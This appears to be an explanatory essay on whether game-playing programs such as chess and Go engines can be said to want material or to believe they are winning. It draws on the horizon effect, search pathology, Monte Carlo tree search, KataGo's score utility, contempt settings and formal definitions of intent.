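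A better argument for the belief reading is that programs score a checkmate within their search above any gain of material. Shannon's weight of 200 for the king had this effect. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, gives an example in which Black is to move and a bishop is attacking Black's rook. Black wins easily by giving up the rook, and today's engines take only a second or two to find a move that does this and forces checkmate in 14. Many programs of 1983 could not search that far, and they put one pawn after another in the bishop's path. The bishop took all four, which left a drawn position. A player who valued the rook only as a means of winning would give it up on seeing the mate, as the modern engines do.

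This fits the desire reading if the program's desires are ranked. The program wants checkmate most, and when its search finds none, it wants material. People's desires are often ranked too. Someone who would leave a concert at once if her child fell ill may still enjoy music for its own sake. In Shannon's formula, the king is just another term in the sum, with a larger weight than the others. If the ranked version is right, the desire for material determines most of the program's moves, because in most positions no checkmate lies within the search horizon.

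One objection to the belief reading is that the search never allows for the possibility that a score is wrong. A player who regarded material as a sign of winning would trust it more in a quiet endgame than when her own king was exposed. Minimax treats a score of +5 the same way in every position, just as it would if the rules awarded the game to whoever had more material at the horizon. The programmer can build some caution into the scores, for example with a term for king safety, but the search then treats the adjusted score as final.

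The units of the scores don't settle the question either. If we replace the four scores in the table with 0.90, 0.95, 0.50 and 0.60 and call them chances of winning, the program will still play A, because minimax depends only on which numbers are larger. (This isn't true of programs that average their scores.) So a minimax program that maximises pawns and one that maximises a rising function of pawns labelled "probability of winning" will play identically, and the label is no evidence that one has a desire and the other a belief.

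### The horizon effect

Both readings have to account for a peculiar kind of blunder, which Hans Berliner called the horizon effect. He traced it to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rules for ending the search in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner 1973). He expanded the analysis with worked positions in his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner 1974).

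In one position, a black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, Black will trap it by pushing a pawn to c4. The program, playing White, searches three plies and then plays out any captures, so its search of the retreat shows that the bishop will be lost. It then tries e5, a pawn move that attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, and the program scores the exchange as acceptable. Black does better to capture the pawn, after which White retreats the bishop to b3.

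That is the third ply, and the search stops. Black can still trap the bishop by pushing the pawn to c4, but the extra search leaves this move out because it is not a capture. The program scores the position as one in which White has lost a pawn and kept the bishop, and plays e5.

Once Black has taken the pawn, the threat is back within the horizon. The program then gives up a rook for a bishop, which again leaves just enough moves for its threatened bishop to retreat to b3 before the search stops. Berliner had seen programs continue in this way for five or six moves and turn a clear advantage into a hopeless position. By Shannon's weights, White loses a pawn (1), the difference between a rook and a bishop (2), and then the threatened bishop anyway (3), for a total of 6, whereas it would have lost only 3 by accepting the bishop's loss at the start.

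Berliner explained the blunder as a false belief. Leaving out moves that trap a piece, he wrote, "leads the program to believe something exists that really does not". On the belief reading, which adopts his explanation unchanged, the program wants to win, thinks that keeping the bishop will help, and wrongly believes it has kept it.

The horizon effect is a problem for the desire reading, because a program that wanted material would not throw it away. A defender of this reading can borrow Berliner's explanation and say that the program wants the bishop and falsely believes it is safe. In that case, the horizon effect gives us no reason to prefer either reading. Or she can say that the program wants a high score at the end of the current search, which every move in Berliner's example achieves. But by the time the game reaches the position that the program scored so highly, a new search has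 moved the horizon further ahead, and the old score plays no part in the choice of move. A desire that is satisfied two or three plies ahead in the search, but never on the board, would fully explain the moves, but it is not a desire for material.

In 1983, Friedel used the effect to save a lost game against a commercial chess computer. The computer, playing Black, had a knight stuck in the corner, where Friedel's king could take it. Taking it would have lost, because the computer, with no knight left to protect, could have advanced its king and won with its pawns. Friedel moved his king away instead. In the computer's search, the winning king move let Friedel come back and take the knight, so it sacrificed a pawn to delay the capture, and later sacrificed another. With those pawns gone, Friedel could take the knight and draw.

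A program may also take a gain too early because a larger one lies beyond its search horizon, which Berliner called the positive horizon effect. In his example, White has a bishop, a knight and a pawn close to becoming a queen. If White pushes the pawn immediately, Black can give up a knight for it, and White must then force checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is notoriously hard. Two preparatory bishop moves, which Black cannot prevent, would guarantee the queen. The program searches three plies, finds the gain in material, and pushes the pawn. Berliner complained that the evaluation function "insists on maximizing" whatever it detects within the horizon, when the pawn could safely have waited.

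This time Berliner's wording suits the desire reading. It also fits his example, a position in which he expected every program of the day to move its king to e3, the most central square available. Although e3 is the best square according to the evaluation function, the program would have to move the king off it on the next turn, to d2 or f3. Even a weak player would see that this gains nothing, and that the king wins easily by going round the edge of the board to attack undefended pawns. A central king is usually a sign of progress in the endgame. Here it is not, but the program would centralize its king anyway, as we would expect if it wanted a central king for its own sake. A defender of the belief reading can reply that the program still takes centrality as a sign of progress and cannot discover that it is a bad one here.

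### When deeper search makes play worse

Programmers dealt with particular horizon blunders by searching deeper. One remedy in Berliner's time was to extend the program's intended line by two plies to check that the threat had really gone. This catches threats that take one move to carry out but not those that take two, and Berliner concluded that shifting the horizon could not solve the problem. Still, deeper search generally produces better play in chess, and *Research Re* cites several studies that found a strong correlation between search depth and quality of play.

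It proved surprisingly hard to explain why deeper search improves play. Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko recount in *Search Versus Knowledge* that Beal set out in 1980 to show mathematically that backed-up values are more trustworthy than the scores they come from, but in his model they were slightly less trustworthy. Nau independently showed that in an infinite class of game trees, deeper search makes decisions more and more random unless the search reaches the end of the game. Researchers call this search pathology.

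Minimax can multiply an evaluation function's errors. If White is to move in a lost position with two legal moves, both must lead to lost positions. Suppose the evaluation function scores a lost position as won a tenth of the time, independently in each case. Minimax takes the higher score on White's move, so a single mistake is enough to make the original position look won. The chance of this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, nearly twice the original error. On Black's move, minimax takes the lower score, which similarly increases the chance that a position won for White looks lost. The error shrinks in other positions, such as those in which both moves win, but these reductions need not make up for the increases. *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* reports that in a simple model where every position is won or lost and both sides have equal chances, the error at the root approaches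 0.5, the same as a coin toss, as the search deepens.

Nau found the same behaviour in a playable game invented by Judea Pearl. Each square of a board contains a 1 or a 0 at random. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws away one half, the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square is left. The player who moved last wins if that square contains a 1, and otherwise loses. The game is fair when about 38% of the squares contain a 1. A board with more 1s is more likely to be a win for the last player, so the obvious evaluation function is the number of 1s still on the board. It also becomes much more accurate towards the end. When seven or fewer moves remained, looking further ahead tended to help. With more moves to go, searching deeper increasingly often made the correct choice less likely, until the search came close to the end of the game.

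In this game, a deeper search makes the program less likely to find the winning move. Searching remains a flawless method of getting a high score, because at any depth it finds exactly how many 1s the player can guarantee at the search horizon. On the desire reading, then, nothing has gone wrong, but on the belief reading the program looks at more evidence and reaches worse conclusions.

*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 1985) identifies the fault in the program's reasoning. The program needs an estimate of the minimax value but computes the minimax of estimates, which Abramson calls "a cardinal sin of statistics". Anyone who treated the counts as evidence would know that the highest of several unreliable numbers is probably too high, and would allow for it. Programmers can make a program allow for it too. Abramson reports that replacing maximums and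 minimums with rules that combine estimated probabilities of winning had cured every pathology observed up to then.

On the belief reading, an ordinary minimax program has a sensible aim but reasons poorly, while on the desire reading it reasons perfectly but has a strange aim. Dennett's advice to assume rationality seems to favour the desire reading, but only if we are willing to suppose that a player of Pearl's game cares about the number of 1s on the board and not about the last square.

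### Why chess mostly escapes

Plaat says that search pathology is infrequent in practice, and researchers have offered several explanations. Beal, and separately Bratko and Gams, argued in 1982 that real games differ from the early models because neighbouring positions resemble each other. If White is winning after one move, White is probably winning after most of the others, so the evaluation function's errors matter less. Nau found in a simulation that a strong resemblance between neighbouring positions could remove the pathology.

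Pearl doubted that the resemblance in chess was strong enough, since a player who tries hard can ruin almost any position in one move. He thought chess programs benefit from these blunders because a line that ends in early checkmate can be scored exactly, and a deeper search finds more such lines. Abramson tested this on Pearl's own game by adding a few patterns that guarantee a win, such as a complete row of 1s, to the evaluation function. He gave them the highest possible score, above any count of squares. He then played 100 random games at each search depth on boards of several sizes. The new function produced no pathology in the cases where the plain count had.

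This result also helps to explain why programmers score checkmate so high. The high score makes the program choose a win that its search finds, and it gives the tree some values that are certain, which makes the rest of the search more reliable. Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, went further and argued that pathology disappears if errors become less likely in deeper searches, even if the game has no special property.

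Sadikov and colleagues studied a real endgame, king and rook against king, for which they had the exact number of moves to checkmate from every position. They added random errors of a chosen size to these numbers, ran minimax searches up to 32 plies deep, and compared the backed-up numbers with the true ones. The search hardly improved the numbers and often made them worse. White chooses the smallest distance to mate, and the smallest of several noisy distances is usually too small, so the backed-up values were too optimistic. But this bias affected all the moves about equally, so their order changed little. After the researchers subtracted the bias, the remaining error fell sharply with depth, provided the original errors were moderate. White also mated faster in actual games when it searched deeper, up to a limit that depended on the quality of the evaluation function.

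If the backed-up number were the program's belief about how far away checkmate is, deeper search would often have made that belief less accurate while improving the program's moves. It makes more sense to credit the program with beliefs about which move is better and to ignore the size of the number.

Chess does not entirely escape lookahead pathology. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found situations in two chess endgames where looking further ahead made decisions worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, used the engine Stockfish to judge thousands of chess positions. In 40 to 50% of them, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to a correct move changed which side was winning. They then built artificial games in which wrong moves were about as likely to change the winner in every position, and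 found pathology in both minimax and Monte Carlo tree search. They left open whether the pathology in Monte Carlo tree search also occurs in real games. If so much of chess looks like this, the similarity between neighbouring positions can hardly be the only reason chess mostly avoids pathology.

### If the scores were perfect

Epstein calls an evaluation function perfect if it ranks all positions in the order of their game-theoretic values, with every won position above every drawn one and every drawn one above every lost one. A program with such a function needs to look only one ply ahead. In the example at the start, the position after A1 would score lower than the one after B1, so the program would play B. Choosing the highest score and choosing the best result are then the same policy, in the sense that they always lead to equally good results. The desire reading and the belief reading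 still describe the program differently, but there is no longer a position in which a move is a mistake on one reading and not on the other.

A program can play badly even with perfect scores if it combines them badly. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that, in their most unforgiving games, Monte Carlo tree search can get worse with more search even though it receives the exact value of every position it visits. This happens if it spreads its samples too evenly, because the averages for good and bad moves then become nearly equal.

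Nobody has a perfect evaluation function for the whole of chess, but programmers can construct one for endgames with few pieces. They start from finished games and work backwards, storing the value of each position in a table. The result is an endgame tablebase, which Epstein calls a closing book. The tablebase of the checkers program Chinook contained about 443 billion positions, covering every position with eight or fewer pieces. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had all the chess positions with five or fewer pieces.

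### When every winning move ties

A program that uses only the exact terminal utilities may never win the endgame with king and rook against king, even though it might seem the clearest case of a program that aims at winning. White can force checkmate within 16 moves from almost every position. Any move that does not lose the rook or stalemate Black therefore leads to a position worth +1, so the utilities do not distinguish between these moves. If the program settles ties by taking the first move on its list, it may move the rook back and forth until Black can claim a draw after 50 moves, even though it could still have forced a win after each one.

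The table correctly gives each of these positions a value of +1 because White can win from there, but the values don't show how to win. The program also needs a measure of progress, usually distance to mate, which is the number of moves to checkmate if both sides play perfectly. Deep Blue's tables stored the number of moves to completion along with the positions. Sadikov and colleagues also used distance to mate, but their version contained errors, so they had to stop White from repeating positions as well.

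A programmer can build the same measure into the terminal utilities. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives a minimax procedure for a small game in which players fill the empty cells of a board. The procedure scores a win at depth d as 10 − d, a loss as −10 + d and a draw as 0, so a win after three plies is worth 7 and a win after five is worth 5. As long as no game lasts ten plies, every win scores above a draw and every draw above a loss, so depth affects the ranking only among wins and among losses.

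Neither reading fits distance to mate well. It can't be a sign of winning, as material was, because the program already has the exact result. On the desire reading, the program wants to win quickly, which predicts its moves. But the programmer added the preference for speed so that the program would win at all, and another measure might have worked as well. Some chess tablebases count the moves to the next capture or pawn move, since either one restarts the count towards the 50-move draw. A program that follows such a table may give up a piece it could have kept, or take longer to checkmate, and still win every won position. If we say that the program using distance to mate wants a quick win, we would have to say that this one wants captures and pawn moves, although the two programs differ only in how they choose between winning moves.

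When the program is losing, the score of −10 + d makes it put off the loss for as long as possible. Delay helps only if the opponent might still make a mistake, but minimax computes the values as if the opponent will play perfectly.

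## Does it matter whether the program uses minimax, alpha-beta or Monte Carlo tree search?

The scores from an evaluation function rank positions and also give the differences between them. For example, a score of 9 is 4 higher than a score of 5. Whether the size of that difference affects play depends on how the search combines the scores, so two programs with the same evaluation function can behave as though they had different preferences.

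### Order and size

Suppose White can play *a* or *b*, and Black has two replies to each. After *a*, Black's replies lead to positions that score 3 and 9. After *b*, they lead to positions that score 4 and 5. Minimax plays *b*, but a program that averages the scores of Black's replies with equal weight plays *a*. Replacing the 3 with 0 and the 9 with 8 keeps the four scores in the same order.

| Scores after a | Scores after b | Minimax | Equal-weight average |
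|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 9 | 4 and 5 | 3 against 4, plays b | 6 against 4.5, plays a |
| 0 and 8 | 4 and 5 | 0 against 4, plays b | 4 against 4.5, plays b |

Minimax would play b under any recoding that kept the scores in the same order, because it only checks which score is higher. The averaging program plays a only if the step from 5 up to the best score is bigger than the step from 4 down to the worst. Those steps are 4 and 1 with the original scores, so it plays a, and 3 and 4 with the new ones, so it plays b.

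Decision theorists call a preference ordinal if it only ranks outcomes, and cardinal if the sizes of the differences between them are also meaningful. We can infer only a ranking from a minimax program's choices. The weights in Shannon's formula still matter, since they determine whether a position with an extra rook ranks above one with four extra pawns. But nothing in the program's play corresponds to +10 being twice as good as +5. In a program that averages scores, the sizes of the differences affect its choices, although the unit and zero point are still arbitrary, as they are for temperatures. If we double all four original scores and add 1, the averages become 13 and 10, and the program still plays a.

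Alpha-beta chooses the same moves as full minimax, so its choices are just as uninformative about size. They can also mislead anyone who tries to reconstruct the program's reasons. If the program examines b first, it will abandon a on finding the 3, without scoring the reply that leads to the 9. It would therefore be wrong to say that the program saw the 9 and thought it too risky.

Gao (2021), in *On AO\*, Proof Number Search and Minimax Search*, describes how one kind of tree can serve several searches, depending on the rule for combining values where the opponent moves. One rule gives minimax, and another takes an expected value, as if the opponent's reply were random. A third adds the values, which gives proof-number search, a method for establishing who wins a game. In this search, every unfinished position starts at 1, and the sum counts the positions the program still has to settle.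 Moves a and b would both start at 2. That number measures the work left to do, so it shouldn't be read as a preference about the board.

### How sampling approaches minimax

Monte Carlo tree search averages its results, but it samples Black's stronger replies more often, so those replies soon count for more in the average. Baudiš and Gailly, who developed the Go program Pachi, describe the method as based on a "probabilistic minimax tree".

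In the original example, let p be the share of samples that go to Black's better reply, and assume it is the same after both moves. Then a averages 9 − 6p and b averages 5 − p, and the two are equal when p is 0.8. With equal weights, p is 0.5 and the program chooses a. When p is above 0.8, it chooses b. In the usual form of Monte Carlo tree search, p approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, so the averages approach 3 and 4 and the program chooses b, as minimax does.

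The size of the scores therefore matters most in a short Monte Carlo tree search. It also affects how quickly the search settles on a move. Baudiš (2013), in *Game Algorithms*, explains that the program chooses what to sample next by adding a bonus for seldom-tried moves to each move's average result. If a programmer multiplied every score by ten and left the bonus unchanged, the bonus would have little effect, and the search would concentrate on moves that did well early. With a limited number of samples, the program might then play a different move.

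Real programs always have a limited number of samples. *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree*, a study of Go positions that give such programs trouble, includes capturing races and close endgames. In positions like these, we can't assume that a program has found the minimax choice just because it would find it with enough samples.

### Large advantages in dark chess

In dark chess, also called Fog of War chess, you see only the squares your own pieces can legally move to, so a program usually doesn't know exactly which position it is in. Because it has to weigh several possibilities, the sizes of the scores matter even if it searches well.

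In *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, Zhang and Sandholm (2021) built a dark-chess program that converts Stockfish's evaluation x, in pawns, to tanh(x/6), which is steepest at zero and flattens out towards +1 and −1. An advantage of 3 pawns becomes 0.46, 6 pawns become 0.76, and 12 pawns become 0.96, so the first 3 pawns add more than twice as much as going from 6 to 12.

The rescaling makes the program cautious when it is ahead. Suppose one move leaves it six pawns up wherever a hidden enemy bishop is. Another leaves it twelve pawns up if the bishop is on one square and level if it is on another, and the two squares are equally likely. Both moves average six pawns up, but after the rescaling the safe move is worth 0.76 and the gamble 0.48. The program would gamble only if the better outcome had at least about a 79% chance. When it is losing, the preference reverses, because the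 curve is symmetrical. It would choose an even chance of being level or twelve pawns down over being six pawns down for certain.

Zhang and Sandholm rescaled the scores because, beyond a certain point, a higher evaluation does not indicate a substantially higher probability of victory. This is the belief reading, which treats the score as evidence about who will win. But the same curve would also fit a program that wanted material for its own sake and cared less about each extra pawn. We can infer from cardinal scores how strongly the program favours one outcome over another, but not whether it values the outcome as an end or as a sign of something else.

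The same researchers later built Obscuro, which kept the rescaling. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes it as the first superhuman program for this game. Stockfish's score for a position roughly equals the score after the best next move, but Obscuro's solving method would normally begin by giving every move the same probability, so the position's value would suddenly change from a maximum to an average. If one move out of 30 recaptures a queen and scores 0, while the rest score −0.9, the value would drop at once from 0 to −0.87. Zhang and Sandholm avoided this by putting all the initial weight on the move that Stockfish rates highest.

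### Giving points away in Go

A game of Go ends with a points score, but the terminal utility records only who won, so a win by half a point and a win by 50 points are both worth +1. Suppose a program can choose between a move that keeps a lead of about 20 points and wins 97% of the time, and another that cuts the lead to 3 points but wins 99% of the time. If it maximises its probability of winning, it will choose the second move.

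Human experts can easily mistake this for carelessness. In March 2016, AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. A professional commentator called its 80th move in the first game "slack". Kierulf, in *Four More Games*, wondered whether AlphaGo had calculated that it was winning and was removing Lee's possibilities in that area to reduce the risk of losing. This was a guess, since he did not have AlphaGo's evaluation of the move.

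The American Go E-Journal reported that in the second game, according to DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, AlphaGo estimated a high chance of winning from the midway point, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. Someone who thinks a game is close is likely to see a move that loses points as a mistake.

In the fourth game, AlphaGo fell behind and made threats that Lee could easily refute. Kierulf noted in *Wishful Thinking* that the program optimises its chance of winning, not its margin. Losing by 30 points is therefore no worse for it than losing by half a point, which explains why it would risk a larger loss but not why it chose threats that could not work. Kierulf also pointed out that some of these threats reduced future opportunities it might have needed for a comeback.

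Noise may partly explain why programs that use Monte Carlo tree search give up points. In a note, Althöfer quotes Petr Baudiš, who attributes the method's unreasonable play in very good or very bad positions to a "low signal-to-noise ratio". Suppose two moves really win 99.0% and 99.2% of the time, and the program plays out 1,000 sample games for each. The worse move will come out ahead in roughly three cases out of ten. A program that gives up points may be reducing its risk, as Kierulf suggested, which would support saying that it is playing safe. But it may simply be unable to tell the moves apart, which would not support that description.

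Even a program that can tell them apart may be wrong to give up the points. A contributor to the online discussion *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* suggested that a larger margin protects the program against things it has overlooked, and that this could be worth more than the small loss in estimated winning probability. A player who suspected she had overlooked something would keep the extra points for that reason, even if she cared only about winning.

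### Dynamic komi and KataGo's score term

Programmers could make a program play for points by having it average the points. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) explains why this leads to weaker play. Suppose that one move wins by half a point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, for an average of +0.45. Another wins by 60 points 20% of the time and otherwise loses by 10, for an average of +4. A program that maximised average points would choose the second move and lose four games out of five.

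Dynamic komi is a less drastic change. Komi is the compensation White receives for moving second, which was 7.5 points in AlphaGo's match, according to Google. With dynamic komi, the program also adds or subtracts points before it records each sampled game as a win or a loss. A program that leads by 20 points might subtract 15 from its own score, so only a win by more than 15 counts. The two moves that won 99.0% and 99.2% of the time might now win 55% and 60%. With 1,000 samples each, the program would rank them wrongly only about 1% of the time.

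When the program is far behind, the adjustment goes the other way. Programs are often far behind in handicap games, where the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. A program that is 20 points down might count any loss by less than 15 points as a win. Taken literally, this scoring means the program is trying to lose by less than 15 points. Its programmer hopes it will stay close enough to win when the weaker player makes mistakes.

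*Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) compared several versions of dynamic komi in the Go program CGI, using 250 games per version at one second per move. Without dynamic komi, CGI won 80.8% of its even games against a baseline program, but its win rate in handicap games fell from 74% to 10.8% as the handicap grew. In these handicap games, CGI did better when the komi was set from an estimate of the territory than when it was fixed, so it won more often when it was maximising something other than its estimated chance of winning.

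KataGo, a Go program that learns from self-play, adds points to its utility permanently. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) gives two reasons for this: to make the program more useful for analysing human games, and to improve its handicap play. If x is the final margin, x₀ the margin that the network expects at the start of the search and b the width of the board, the utility is

u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b).

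The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rewards points and always lies between −c and +c. KataGo's main training run used a c of 0.5 for the first two days and 0.4 after that. With c at 0.4, every win is worth at least 0.6 and every loss at most −0.6, so no number of points can make a loss better than a win.

Points can still outweigh a small difference in the probability of winning. If x₀ is 20 and b is 19 in the earlier example, and we ignore the uncertainty about each margin, the move that keeps the 20 points is worth 0.94 + 0 = 0.94. The move that gives up 17 of them is worth 0.98 − 0.19 = 0.79, so KataGo would keep the points. Near the expected margin, one extra point is worth about as much as two-thirds of a percentage point in the probability of winning. Far from the expected margin, the curve is nearly flat, which keeps the program from playing for an unlikely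 60-point win.

KataGo resets x₀ to the predicted score at the start of every search. The score term for a 20-point win is therefore 0.21 if the network predicts a level game, and zero if it predicts a 20-point win. If we read the utility as a desire, we have to say that the program values the same result differently from one move to the next. It is easier to attribute to the program a lasting aim of winning, preferably by a little more than the network currently predicts.

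### What a draw is worth

Chess programmers have a similar setting for draws, called contempt. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Contempt Factor*, it reflects how much stronger or weaker the program is than its opponent. A draw gets a negative score if the program is presumed stronger and a positive score if it is presumed weaker. Costalba (2012), in *Add experimental contempt factor*, added a crude version to Stockfish that replaced the usual score of zero for a draw by repetition or under the 50-move rule.

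In a minimax program, contempt changes how a draw ranks against other positions. If a draw scores −0.21, the program prefers an unfinished position at −0.20 to a draw, but still takes the draw over a position at −0.30. A programmer can get the same choices by adding 0.21 to every unfinished position from the program's point of view, since only the comparison with the draw matters. A contributor to *To analysis.sesse.net owner : disable contempt*, a forum thread, found that a later version of Stockfish did roughly this. The bonus went to whichever side was to move at the root, so the displayed score rose and fell with each turn. Anyone who read the score as the program's opinion of the position would have thought that opinion kept changing.

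A program can also get worse results if it values draws too highly. At the 1990 world microcomputer championship in Lyon, the program Échec scored a repeated position at about +4 pawns and drew a game that it had almost won. It was following its estimate of what a draw was worth against a stronger opponent, though a spectator might have called this timid.

The value of a draw has a more direct effect on a program that averages. As noted earlier, six wins and four losses in ten games average 0.2, and so do two wins and eight draws. Lc0 (2023), the developers' account of a new version of the open-source chess program Lc0, describes a setting that lowers the value of a draw from 0 to −1. This suits a must-win game, in which a draw is as bad as a loss. Six wins and four losses still average 0.2, but two wins and eight draws now average −0.6. The only change to the order of win, draw and loss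 is that a draw now ranks level with a loss, yet the program strongly prefers the riskier option of six wins and four losses.

The Lc0 developers reported that an earlier setting of this kind had little effect on the openings the program chose. Their new contempt setting instead uses the difference in playing strength between the two sides to adjust the predicted chances of a win, a draw and a loss. For a game in which Lc0 starts without one of its knights, they suggest treating it as 250 rating points stronger than its opponent. Both lowering the value of a draw and adjusting the predictions can make the program avoid draws, but the first looks like a change in what it wants and the second like a change in what it believes about its opponent.

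### The opponent in the search

Any search that includes the opponent's moves needs an assumption about how the opponent chooses them. When the program plays White, minimax assumes that Black will choose the reply that is worst for White according to White's own evaluation function. This gives Black the opposite preferences and the same blind spots. If the function doesn't detect a mating attack, the search treats Black as unaware of it too. Averaging Black's replies with equal weight treats Black as moving at random. In Monte Carlo tree search, Black's simulated moves are erratic at first and improve as the samples accumulate.

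This makes it harder to say why an averaging program plays a in the original example. We could say that it is willing to risk getting 3 for the chance of 9, or that it thinks Black will miss the right reply half the time. The weight of one half fits both descriptions, and nothing else in the program would decide between them.

Dark chess shows how much a program's assumptions about its opponent can affect its play. Zhang and Sandholm tested their 2021 program against a simpler one that also used Stockfish's evaluation. The simpler program took hidden information into account for only one ply, then searched as though both players could see the whole board. The 2021 program won their 100-game match 59.5 to 40.5. It also bluffed, for example by attacking with unprotected pieces, which its designers say the simpler program could never do. A bluff works only if the opponent doesn't know the piece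 is unprotected, so a program that assumes the opponent can see everything has no reason to try one. If we say the 2021 program intended to deceive its opponent, our evidence comes from how it models the opponent's knowledge, not from its evaluation function.

The full program was still pessimistic in other ways. When it added positions that its earlier search had missed, it assumed that the opponent knew exactly where all the pieces were. It lost 9–1 to Luis Chan, then the top player on the game's blitz rating list. It often gained a large advantage and then lost it in the endgame, which Zhang and Sandholm attributed to overly pessimistic play. Its rescaled scores also favour caution when it is far ahead, and a ten-game match cannot show how much the pessimism and the rescaling each contributed.

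## Which outcomes of a line of play does the program intend?

While winning a game, a program captures some pieces, gives up others and drives the enemy king around the board. Even if we agree that it wants to win, or to get a high score, we still have to decide which of these events it intends. Some may be means to its end, while others may be side effects that it foresees and accepts. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition that separates means from side effects. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, reports that a well-known textbook by Shoham and Leyton-Brown calls the attempt to find one "the road to hell".

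### A test for what an agent intends

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that action just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it.

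Let u(a) be the value of the chosen action, and let u(b | o) be the value of another action b when outcome o is guaranteed. The agent intends o if u(b | o) ≥ u(a). Both values come from the agent's own beliefs and utility. Most agents' beliefs and utilities are hard to determine, but a chess program's search tree can stand in for its beliefs about the game, and the evaluations at the tree's leaves can stand in for its utility.

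Suppose White has a queen on d3, a rook on e5 and a knight on e7, and Black has a king on h8 and pawns on g7 and h7. The other pieces do not interfere. White takes the h7 pawn with the queen, giving check. The knight guards g8, so Black's king must take the queen on h7. White then moves the rook to h5, which is checkmate because the rook controls the h-file, the knight guards g6 and g8, and Black's own pawn blocks g7.

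Suppose also that a quiet move would lead to a draw, and that White would lose the game if it lost its queen without compensation. A program that calculates these outcomes will value the sacrifice at +1 and the quiet move at 0.

| Guaranteed with the quiet move | Value of the quiet move | Does the program intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – |
| Checkmate | +1 | Yes |
| Black's king on h7 | +1 | Yes |
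| White's queen lost | −1 | No |

Putting the king on h7 raises the quiet move's value to +1 because White's rook can then give mate as before. The program therefore intends the mate as its end and the king's move to h7 as a means. It does not intend to lose the queen, even though it knows it will.

A related test gives the same answers. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes the view that agents intend those effects without which they would consider the action a failure. The sacrifice would have failed if the king had stayed on h8, but not if White had somehow given mate and kept the queen, so drawing the king off h8 is intended and losing the queen is not.

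### Several reasons for one move

An agent may have several reasons for an action, none of them sufficient alone. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and who would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. They therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that together pass the test, and no smaller part of the set would pass. The second condition excludes the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives.

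With Shannon's formula, it often takes more than one guaranteed outcome to change the program's choice of move. Suppose a knight move wins a pawn (+1), doubles two of Black's other pawns (+0.5) and reduces White's mobility by three moves (−0.3), for a total of 1.2, while a quiet move scores 0. If the quiet move were guaranteed to win the pawn too, it would score 1, and if it were guaranteed only to double the pawns, it would score 0.5. In either case the program would still play the knight move. If both outcomes were guaranteed, the quiet move would score 1.5 and the program would play it instead. The program therefore intends to win the pawn and to double the other two, but not to lose mobility.

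Ward and colleagues' last refinement deals with chance. A spy sends a submarine false directions to lead it into a minefield, but sometimes the signal does not arrive and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it then enters the minefield, the spy did not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever the spy did. The definition therefore holds an outcome fixed only in the circumstances where this is needed to make the alternative as good.

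This refinement is the main difference from an earlier definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). That paper uses much the same test as Ward and colleagues to decide whether an agent intends to affect a variable, such as whether a patient lives. If so, the agent intends a particular value of the variable when it considers that value possible and no other possible value would be better. A surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation therefore intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

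Ward and colleagues object that the agent may be unable to influence the best possible value. Suppose a chess program scores a win after d plies as 10 − d, and assigns a small probability to Black forfeiting right after White's next move, whatever that move is. A forfeit after one ply is worth 9, and the queen sacrifice, which gives mate after three plies, is worth 7. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program plays the sacrifice intending to win by forfeit, and does not intend the mate. On Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the mate and not the forfeit, because the forfeit could equally have followed the quiet move. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "hopes" is often a better word than "intends" when chance is involved, as when someone buys a lottery ticket. But the program does more than hope for the mate, which their definition does not count as intended.

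Both definitions also depend on which alternatives we consider. Suppose another sacrifice would force mate just as well. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the chosen action with the best alternative in a reference set, which the person applying the definition chooses. If the set includes the other sacrifice, that move is already as good as the chosen one without any guarantee, so the program intends nothing by its choice. If the set contains only the quiet move, the program intends the mate. They often use doing nothing as the alternative, but a chess player cannot pass. Ward and colleagues need only one alternative that passes the test, so the quiet move is enough to establish that the program intends the mate, even if the other sacrifice is also in the set.

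### Does the program intend to lose its queen?

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on criminal law to list twelve requirements for definitions of intent. For example, the agent must have had a choice. When Black's king takes the queen on h7, it is Black's only legal move, so Black does not intend to win a queen. The agent must also have foreseen the result as a possible, though not necessarily likely, effect of its action, judged by what it believed when it acted. The agent need not succeed. Berliner's program pushed a pawn because its search wrongly showed that this would save its bishop, so it intended to save the bishop.

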